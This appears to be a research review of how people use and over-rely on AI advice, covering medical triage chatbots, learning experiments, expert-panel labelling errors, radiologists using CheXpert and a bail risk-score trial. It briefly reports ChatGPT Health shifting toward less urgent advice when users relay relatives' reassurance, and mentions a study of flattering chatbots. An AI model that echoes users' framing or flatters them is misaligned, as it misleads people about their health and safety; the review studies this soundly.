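Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people will benefit. The GP writing in Business Standard says that studies of patient triage with newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

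OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions from the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates 960 of its replies to 60 vignettes written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. This is a serious failure, but no members of the public took part, so the test does not show whether people still fail to give the chatbot information it could have used.

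*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that, in that test, ChatGPT Health's recommendations in borderline cases were far more likely to change when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A user who repeats a relative's reassurance may therefore receive medical advice that echoes it, and mistake that advice for an independent opinion.

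The most encouraging evidence with real patients comes from a chatbot that leads the conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5, with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers and invited corrections before suggesting any diagnosis. In 90% of cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later.

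This suggests that a chatbot can get most of the information it needs if it asks the questions. However, the figure is not directly comparable with the 69% of conversations in Bean and colleagues' study. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the patients' doctors saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. A physician also watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat on safety grounds, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version of the study, reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats. The study had no comparison group, and the patients had already decided to see a doctor, so it could not test whether AMIE would have helped them choose the right kind of care.

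Few studies follow what patients do after using a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that experiments on symptom assessment mostly measured intentions instead of observed behaviour. Basu (2026) notes that evidence from live clinical care is scarce and that existing trials are narrow. Some evidence comes from older kinds of software. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of both patients' intentions and the care they actually sought. After using a symptom-assessment platform, patients were less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately.

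No published study seems to have repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with a current chatbot, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Users probably leave out less information where chatbots now ask more questions. There is less reason to expect users to have become better at choosing among several suggestions, unless chatbots also make clearer which one matters most. Bean and colleagues plan similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

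The closest thing to a replication is a trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, which finished in July 2025 but whose results do not seem to have been published. Its registration on Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, gives a target of 6,360 lay participants and 48 vignettes. Participants named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care, then consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Unlike Bean and colleagues, the researchers can see which answers people changed.

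But their rules for excluding participants could bias the comparison. They planned to drop anyone in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If people who rush make more mistakes, the stricter rule would make DeepSeek look better. They also planned to exclude answers such as "don't know", which may be the most sensible answer for someone whose symptoms have several possible causes.

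## Following advice without understanding it

In Bean and colleagues' experiment, participants could choose the right healthcare service without naming any possible cause of the symptoms. Most measures of reliance would count this as a success because they score only the decision, so they can't distinguish someone who understands the advice from someone who merely complies with it.

Suppose a landlord gives two tenants one month's notice when the law requires two months, and a chatbot tells both that they don't have to leave yet. Both correctly stay, but Farah understands that the notice was too short, while George remembers only that he can stay.

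### When understanding matters

Farah and George do equally well until something goes wrong or changes. If the chatbot has misread the date on the notice, only Farah has a chance of spotting the mistake. If the landlord sends a new notice with the full two months, the advice no longer applies, and George may stay too long. If the case goes to court, George can't tell the judge what was wrong with the notice. Similarly, patients consenting to an operation need to know roughly what it involves and what the alternatives are.

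People constantly depend on things they don't understand, often reasonably. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people may also need trust precisely because explanation is difficult, whereas most research assumes that they trust what they understand. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish trust based on an adviser's reasoning (intrinsic trust) from trust based on its record (extrinsic trust). A patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning may still trust her because she has made correct diagnoses for years. Even a simple explanation can't give someone intrinsic trust if they have no idea what good reasoning on the subject looks like.

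This is a good argument for deference, but it has limits. A record justifies trust only if the adviser earned it on cases like the new one, and Bean and colleagues found that chatbots' exam scores poorly predicted how well people did when using them. Even if the adviser had a perfect record, George still couldn't explain the reasons for its advice to the judge.

### Trust that follows reliability

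Deferring to a chatbot is easier to defend if people would stop deferring to it once it became unreliable. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a chatbot because of its polished design would trust it just as much if its answers got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the answers happen to be good.

They propose a test with three steps:

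1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again. The more it has changed, the more of it was warranted.

People need some way to discover that the AI's accuracy has changed, such as feedback or a published accuracy figure. Without one, even a rational person's trust would stay the same. Researchers also have to keep the style of the answers constant, because a weaker model may write more clumsily, and people may react to the writing instead of the errors.

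How often people follow advice is a poor measure of whether they notice a change in its accuracy. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, a user who can't tell which answers are wrong should still follow them all, as long as she would do worse alone. Her follow rate would then stay the same even if she had noticed the decline. Asking her how likely each answer is to be right would show whether she had noticed it.

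Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a system with a trivial task doesn't measure trust. Even warranted trust doesn't require understanding the advice. George could check a chatbot's accuracy on housing law every month, adjust his trust accordingly, and still not know why his notice was invalid.

### What people learned from nutrition advice

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people who received AI advice learned anything from it that they could use later. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each participant got three questions on each of eight facts.

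Participants answered three questions on each fact, the first without help. On the second, they might get advice from a simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant. The third, again without help, tested whether they had learned the fact. For comparison, each participant had no AI help on some facts. After answering the second question on these facts, they were told whether they were right, and for some they also saw an explanation.

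The researchers measured gains as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who got half of the first questions right and three quarters of the later ones would score 0.5. Each row of the table is a separate experiment with 221 to 268 participants.

| AI help on the second question | Gain on that question, with AI | Gain on that question, no AI | Later gain, after AI help | Later gain, after "right" or "wrong" only | Later gain, after an explanation as feedback |
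|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time. But those who saw a recommendation with an explanation later did no better than those who had been told only whether their answers were right. Making people answer first, as in a sequential design, didn't help them learn either. They learned only when the Meal Assistant gave them the explanation and left them to work out the answer.

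Participants in the AI conditions didn't find out whether their second answer was right, which could have made it harder to learn. That can't be the whole reason, because the people who saw only an explanation didn't find out either, and they did learn. Another possible problem is that most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid crowd workers. However, the third experiment's result held up in a replication with only volunteers (the paper gives their number as 300 in one place and 270 in another).

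Gajos and Mamykina infer that people process an explanation less deeply when a recommendation comes with it. This is plausible, but people may instead have understood the explanation and then forgotten it. The researchers had told them that the Meal Assistant was usually right, and it always was, so accepting its recommendations was a good strategy and people had little reason to remember the explanations.

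The experiments also don't show what happens when the explanation is wrong. No group saw a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiments can't show what the explanation added. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard gained more from the explanation-only design (0.388) than the rest did (0.255).

### New problems without the AI

Researchers have since run the same basic test with language models, taking away the AI and giving people new problems to solve. The results depend heavily on what people use the AI for.

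In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked participants to solve fraction problems and gave some of them access to GPT-5, which had been supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In their first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which removed 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap was smaller, with people who had used the AI solving 71% and those who had worked alone solving 77%.

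In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well at the start. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested.

A trial at the University of Minnesota, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, had the opposite result. About 100 law students summarised unfamiliar legal materials, half of them with AI, and then all of them applied the law to a client's problem without AI. The students who had used AI for the summary did better on the client's problem too. The researchers had predicted the reverse, as one of them explains in a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026). He thinks AI helped the students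 understand the materials.

A reader there objected that 75 minutes was too short to read the materials properly and write a memo. The author replied that the packet was under 5,000 words and that students without AI took 69 minutes on average. So most of them finished, but they may have rushed their reading, and some of the AI group's advantage could have come from having more time to think.

The two findings are compatible. The law students used AI to understand material they needed again in the next task, while many of the people solving fractions used it to avoid the practice they needed. Reyes's experiment on student writing fits this pattern. When students lost access to AI, those who had used it to generate text lost their gains in quality, while those who had used it to explain concepts improved more.

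*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) tested how well people playing patients understood a hospital discharge note after an educator had gone through it with them. The researchers compared three types of educator, one of them a chatbot, and didn't tell participants which type they had until the experiment ended. But a patient could do well on such a test by remembering every instruction in the note and still not notice when one stopped applying.

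An unaided test can also underestimate understanding. Liu and colleagues' participants could skip problems and earned nothing extra for solving them, so some of the drop in their first experiment may reflect lost motivation. An unaided test can overestimate understanding if people keep notes or drafts they wrote with the AI. Asking people how well they understood cannot replace a test. *JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of 16 people without legal training reading court judgments, measures tested comprehension and self-reported understanding separately.

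### Changing a fact

A more direct way to test understanding is to change a fact that the advice depends on. Researchers could show participants the notice that Farah and George received, along with the chatbot's advice to stay, and then tell them that the landlord has sent a new notice giving the full two months. Participants who understand the advice should realise that it no longer holds.

Some participants should instead learn of a change that doesn't matter, such as that the flat is on the third floor, not the second. Otherwise, someone who always abandons the advice after a change would get a perfect score. If people abandon it after 70% of the changes that matter and 55% of those that don't, they probably do so mostly because they suspect that any new detail must be important.

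Researchers using this method can still mistake prior knowledge for understanding of the advice, because some participants will already know the notice period. A separate group could judge the changed case without seeing the advice, to show how many people would have got it right anyway. The method also makes the task easier than it is outside the study, where nobody points out that a fact has changed. George's real difficulty may be connecting the second letter with what the chatbot told him about the first.

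In a related method, which Jacovi and colleagues discuss under the name "simulatability", people predict what the AI will say about a particular case. This measures something slightly different, because a person might correctly predict that a chatbot will repeat its old advice after the new notice arrives without realising that the advice would now be wrong. Researchers who want to measure understanding should therefore also ask people what the tenant should do.

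### Explanations with no content

People may follow advice because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues called reasons without content "placebic". An example is asking to use a photocopier first "because I have to make copies". According to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience was small. Langer's group proposed that people consider a reason carefully only if something prompts them to, and may otherwise notice only whether one was given.

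Researchers could apply this to a chatbot by giving all participants the same recommendation to stay in the flat. One group would see no explanation, another would read that the chatbot had reached its conclusion by analysing the notice, and a third would read that the notice was a month too short. If the empty explanation persuades as many people as the real one, and both persuade more people than giving no explanation, the presence of a reason probably matters more than its content.

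People may have noticed that the explanation was empty and followed the recommendation anyway because the chatbot is usually right, so this doesn't show that they failed to notice. It would help to include some wrong recommendations whose real explanations contain a visible mistake, such as a miscount of weeks. People who read and understand the explanations should reject those recommendations.

Given Langer's finding about small inconveniences, low stakes could make people look more careless than they would be with their own home or health at risk. There is also some evidence that people notice bad reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice from an AI when it was poorly justified. But most adults can assess a moral argument. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of health claims, cites research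 in which explanations made little difference to people who knew little about the subject.

Companies that provide medical software may also be satisfied with an explanation that persuades users without informing them. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) points out that providers of symptom-checking apps explain the advice so that people will trust it enough to follow it and reduce the burden on health services, whereas users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

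### Records of whether people checked

Researchers can also record what people do before they accept advice, such as opening a source, asking a follow-up question or objecting. For example, Schuler and Yang logged how often students looked at a photograph before reporting a threat. These records are useful because people's own accounts may be wrong. Liu and colleagues compared records with people's accounts and found that they matched reasonably well. Of the people who said they hadn't used the AI, 84% had sent it no messages.

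The amount of activity isn't a good measure of understanding, though. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people took comprehension tests after reading summaries of health research, some with a chatbot they could question and some without. Neither the number nor the length of their messages predicted how much better they did with the chatbot. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate link.

Some of the questions a user asks in a chat log may have come from the chatbot. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reports interviews with people who had used chatbots for health information. Some had followed the chatbot's suggested prompts without thinking critically, and only later noticed that they had drifted. These users would look engaged in a log because it would show them asking one question after another.

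Logs also omit checking done elsewhere, such as calling a pharmacist or reading the tenancy agreement. People who already understand the advice also have less reason to check it. Farah might accept the chatbot's answer immediately because she knows the notice period, while George opens three sources and understands none of them. Logs are therefore most useful alongside one of the other tests, to show how people reached the understanding that the test measures.

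### Personal advice in daily life

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied advice that people could act on in their own lives. The researchers, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest.

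About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. These self-reports are closer to behaviour than the ratings of willingness in the legal and medical studies. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised that share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

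The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up, combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than the control group, relative to where each group had started. The difference was 0.09 points. By the follow-up, it had shrunk to 0.02 and was no longer detectable.

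People usually followed the chatbots' advice and were no better off than people who had chatted about gardening. This doesn't show that they relied on chatbots too much, because over-reliance means following advice that should have been rejected, and the researchers didn't establish how much of the advice should have been. Software checked each message for harmful advice and replaced any that it flagged. On review, the researchers judged that only 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful.

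Much of the advice may also have taken little effort to try. If a chatbot suggests an evening walk to someone who sleeps badly, trying it is sensible even if it helps only one person in five. Most people who try it will see no benefit, but following the advice will still have been a reasonable decision.

The control group makes it even harder to tell whether the advice helped. Its members also talked to a chatbot, and most said they had followed its advice too. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of conversation and can't show whether either was better than none. Well-being is also a very broad measure. Someone who followed advice to rewrite a CV or have a mole examined could benefit a great deal without feeling any happier three weeks later.

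People who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 points more at the follow-up than those who didn't. This doesn't prove the advice helped, because the researchers couldn't randomise who followed it. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Among those who had discussed hobbies, the difference was at least as large, at 0.17 points.

Luettgau and colleagues are more concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, which they suggest means that users fail to adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. High stakes are a good reason to check advice more carefully, but they don't make it wrong. A woman whose chatbot tells her to see a doctor about a lump has a lot at stake and should follow the advice. If the advice was equally good at every level of stakes, people should have followed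 it equally often. The finding would be more troubling if people had also followed bad high-stakes advice as readily as good high-stakes advice.

The follow rate itself may be too high. Participants may have said yes to please the researchers, or because they had followed one suggestion out of several. Some would have done the same without the chatbot. But a low follow rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. *Directional AI Advice* makes this point about patients who became less likely to follow their doctors' advice after using a chatbot. They may have avoided unnecessary treatment or turned down treatment they needed.

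A better study would ask people what they planned to do before the conversation, have experts grade the advice they received, and ask at the follow-up which suggestions they had acted on and why. It would also need a group that didn't talk to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes such a group. Some of its 1,400 American participants had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, and the rest had none. The researchers also recorded what people did with the advice. They chose situations in which people were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so a chatbot that agreed with them would often give advice they should reject.

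## When the right answer is disputed or never observed

Experts who grade advice make mistakes, and a researcher who treats their grades as the truth will blame participants for some of those mistakes. This was hardly a problem in the experiments with logic questions, whose answers nobody disputes. In medicine and law, researchers usually have to ask a panel of experts or wait to see what happens. When they wait, they often learn the result of only one of the choices a person could have made.

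### How a panel's mistakes turn into over-reliance

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and a panel of experts mislabels 10% of the cases at random. On average, the panel will mislabel nine of the 90 cases the AI got right and one of the 10 it got wrong.

| | Panel scores the advice as right | Panel scores the advice as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 81 | 9 |
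| **Advice is wrong** | 1 | 9 |

The panel scores 18 pieces of advice as errors, but nine of them are correct. If a woman follows all the advice, researchers will record 18 cases of over-reliance, half of them false.

The panel's labels are even less fair to a man with perfect judgement, who follows the 90 right recommendations and rejects the 10 wrong ones. By those labels, he follows nine of 18 wrong recommendations, so he seems to miss half of the AI's errors. His record on right advice hardly suffers, because he follows 81 of the 82 recommendations that the panel labels right.

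If *a* is the share of advice that is right and *e* is the panel's error rate, the share of apparent AI errors that are false is

*a* × *e* / [*a* × *e* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*)].

This share is one half when the panel errs as often as the AI, and it rises as the AI improves. If the same panel judged an AI that is right 99% of the time, about 92% of the apparent errors would be false. A panel accurate enough to evaluate an older system may therefore be nearly useless for measuring over-reliance on a better one.

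The panel may also make the same mistakes as the AI, for instance because developers trained the AI on labels from similar experts. If the panel mislabels exactly the 10 cases that the AI gets wrong, the AI will appear to have made no errors, and the man who rejected its 10 wrong answers will appear to have under-relied on it 10 times.

### More raters, reported disagreement and follow-up

Adding raters helps if they make different mistakes. If five experts are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority will be wrong in just under 1% of cases. The number of false AI errors in the example then falls from nine to fewer than one. But experts who look at the same blurred image tend to misread it in the same way, so adding more of them helps much less.

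Researchers can also publish each expert's answer and repeat their analysis using only the cases on which the panel clearly agrees. If the result changes, the original result depended on the disputed cases. Reporting only the clear cases would be a mistake, because participants can probably spot bad advice most easily in those cases.

Another option is to ask the experts for probabilities. If they put the chance of a tumour at 70% on average, advice that there is no tumour can count as 0.7 of an error. This gives the right total number of errors over many cases, provided the experts' probabilities are well calibrated.

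Checking what happened to the patient is an alternative, but it did not work for chest X-rays, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only through imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. Where a test exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommended. Records would therefore show the truth mostly for patients whose radiologist suspected something, and reveal little about those wrongly told they were well.

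### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues therefore relied on a panel. They first released their paper in July 2023 and have revised it several times since. The AI system, CheXpert, is a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition without any explanation.

The 227 participants were professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for hospitals, and the rest for a healthcare group in Vietnam. They assessed X-rays from a set of 324 past patients with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. In two of the three versions of the experiment, each radiologist assessed the same patients with and without the AI. In one of these, radiologists waited at least two weeks before reassessing a patient, to give them time to forget the case.

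For each condition, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The probabilities are much more informative than yes-or-no answers because they capture changes too small to flip the answer, such as when the AI moves a radiologist from 10% to 40%.

Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, set the right answers by assessing all 324 patients using both the X-rays and the clinical histories. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues call this a "diagnostic standard" and say explicitly that it is not the literal truth. They argue that patients would benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the combined opinion of several highly experienced specialists. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how often the specialists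 were wrong.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Measured against the panel's answers, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they came no closer to the panel's answers. Seeing clinical histories reduced their average distance from the panel's answers by 4%.

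The average combines benefits and harms. The AI's confident predictions that a condition was absent improved radiologists' assessments, while its uncertain predictions made them worse. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these results, because a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference and participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients.

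### Underweighting the AI and counting evidence twice

More information should never make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, so Agarwal and colleagues tested where radiologists departed from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply with odds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. If the new evidence is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent, the odds rise fourfold to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

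It is difficult to say how much a radiologist should revise her estimate after seeing an AI's prediction, because both look at the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow leads her to put the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. How much she should revise her estimate depends on how much of the evidence behind the prediction she has already used.

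| What the AI's prediction adds to her own reading | Ideal answer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely new evidence (odds × 4) | 50% | 26% |
| Nothing, because the AI reacted to the same shadow (odds × 1) | 20% | 26% |
| Evidence against the disease (odds × 0.5) | 11% | 26% |

She gives the same answer in every row because she makes two mistakes. She always treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, so she starts from a factor of four. She also gives that evidence too little weight, which reduces the factor to about 1.4. She therefore moves too little in the first row. In the second row she should not have moved at all, so she moves too far even though she underweights the AI.

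As in the last row, evidence that suggests disease on its own can count against it when combined with what the radiologist has seen. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 30% for a condition that the panel found in 15% of cases. Taken alone, this suggests disease. But if the AI normally gives a much higher figure when a shadow like this one really is disease, a radiologist who has seen the shadow should find 30% reassuring.

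Agarwal and colleagues estimated the size of both mistakes with the formula

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading).

An ideal decision-maker has *b* = *d* = 1 and measures the strength of the AI's evidence after allowing for its overlap with her own reading. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers had *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and no allowance for overlap. (The table uses *b* = 0.26 but leaves *d* at 1 for simplicity.) Two models that allowed for overlap fitted much worse. They could not explain why AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' probabilities on average, when an ideal decision-maker would have lowered hers.

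The harm comes from double counting the evidence that a person and the AI share. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's predictions can never worsen the decisions of someone who gives her own evidence full weight and only underweights the AI, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Someone who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction. Ignoring it would have had this effect in 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, and in those cases the AI made their answers worse, as the theory predicts. In another 25%, the answers improved, also as predicted, by more than twice as much as they worsened in the first group. The AI was slightly harmful in the remaining half, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

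This account fits the data well, but the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They also take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. The radiologists had seen only 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, which gave them little basis for judging how far its errors overlapped with their own. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, part of the apparent bias may therefore come from missing information.

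A newer experiment suggests that the formula may not describe how people react to AI in general. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI system's verdict on whether each person was more likely than not to be over 21. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion and less when they had been unsure. The formula predicts roughly the opposite, and two rival models fitted the averages better. The results do not directly conflict with those from the radiologists, however, because the radiologists saw a probability and these participants saw only a verdict.

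### A different panel, a different ranking

Agarwal and colleagues also checked their results against other standards of truth. One was the average opinion of all participants except the radiologist being evaluated. It agreed with the Mount Sinai panel in 89% of cases for the two main findings.

| Standard of truth | Share of radiologists less accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai panel | 78% |
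| Mount Sinai panel, clear cases only | 61% |
| Other participants, using X-rays alone | 48% |
| Other participants, using X-rays and histories | 43% |

A disagreement over 11% of cases is thus enough to change whether the AI does better or worse than most radiologists. Neither standard is clearly better. The specialists were more expert, but there were only five of them, while the participants' standard averaged about 16 opinions per case. But the participants may have shared mistakes, which their average would count as correct. The two groups disagreed much more about whether a patient was abnormal in any way. The panel's standard labelled 19% of cases abnormal, and the participants' standard labelled 51%.

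The finding that AI predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others held up under the alternative standards. Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations about who should make each diagnosis depend more on the panel. They conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Reaching that conclusion requires knowing how often the AI is right compared with radiologists, and the answer changes with the panel.

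The choice of measure also matters. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same 227 radiologists' answers on 15 findings, counting an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Most of these findings are rare, so a radiologist who ruled out every finding for every patient would probably also score above 90%. High agreement with the panel is therefore weak evidence of skill.

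Martin also found that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. Each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain. This is only an association, so it does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

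### Newer evidence on clinicians

Studies of language models have found a similar gap between an AI's performance alone and doctors' performance when using it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), in one randomised study, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model performed well alone. A later trial with patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

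Other radiologists have seemed far too ready to follow AI, as in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. This is consistent with the finding that radiologists underweight AI, because people can adjust their judgments less than the evidence justifies on average and still follow many wrong suggestions. The mammogram readers had also just seen 10 correct suggestions in a row.

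Evidence from everyday practice covers far more patients but lacks a standard for judging which diagnoses are correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

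The agreement rates cannot show whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is an insensitive measure because most patients would survive whatever the radiologist decided about a doubtful scan, and patients who take blood thinners for a clot that was never there will rarely die as a result. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them, so at least some must have been relying on it inappropriately, unless they saw very different patients.

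### Judges and risk scores in Dane County

A court can wait for the outcome instead of asking a panel, but its decisions then determine which outcomes can be observed. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature, without payment.

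The judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of cases and decided the others without it. This score uses age and criminal history to predict whether a person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a local formula converts it into a recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from interim data, which include about 40% of the trial's eventual cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call it an error if the judge releases someone on a signature who is then arrested again, or demands bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. Only the first kind of error is visible, because when a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Some people pay the bail and go home, but they may behave differently with money at stake.

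Comparing re-arrest rates among the people released does not solve this problem, because a judge who releases only the safest 10% will have a low re-arrest rate even though they demand bail from many people unnecessarily.

### What randomising the score reveals

Randomisation offers a way round the problem. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 people's cases without seeing the score and another 1,000 after seeing it.

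| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not re-arrested | 560 | 575 |
| Released, re-arrested | 140 | 145 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

With the score, the judge releases five more people who are re-arrested. To count unnecessary bail decisions, researchers need to know *N*, the number of people in each group who would not be re-arrested if released. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were randomly assigned to them. Unnecessary bail is then *N* − 560 without the score and *N* − 575 with it, so the score prevents about 15 unnecessary bail decisions whatever *N* is.

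The score has therefore reduced errors by 10 overall. Randomising the score identifies this change but not the total number of errors the judge makes. Without the score, the number of unnecessary bail decisions could be anything from 15 to 295. Randomising also cannot show whether demanding bail from a particular defendant was a mistake.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. In the example, the score leads to 15 fewer unnecessary bail decisions but five more releases followed by re-arrest. It therefore improves decisions overall only if an unnecessary bail decision is more than a third as bad as a release followed by re-arrest.

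The method requires several assumptions:

- **Random provision.** Which cases come with a score must be unrelated to the defendants, and every case must have had some chance of either treatment. The trial's design guarantees both.
- **No other route to the outcome.** The score may affect a defendant's behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and some of them behaved differently as a result.
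- **No influence between cases.** Seeing a score in one case must not change the judge's decision in the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge who sees scores in half of all cases might gradually learn to decide like the formula in the other half. The trial would then underestimate the score's effect.

Researchers do not have to know everything the judge knew. This is an advantage because a judge may respond to something in the hearing that never enters the records.

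The score alone is harder to evaluate because no defendant's case was decided by it alone. When the score-based recommendation is bail but the judge releases the person, researchers can see whether bail would have been unnecessary. They can't see whether someone would have been re-arrested if the judge demanded bail despite a recommendation to release. If there were 40 such people, anywhere from none to all of them might have been re-arrested, so researchers can give only a range. In Dane County, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision when the two differed, which kept the range fairly narrow.

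### What the trial found

The judge went against the score's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the score raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, so the judge was evidently paying some attention to it, but it did not detectably change the number of errors, either overall or of either kind.

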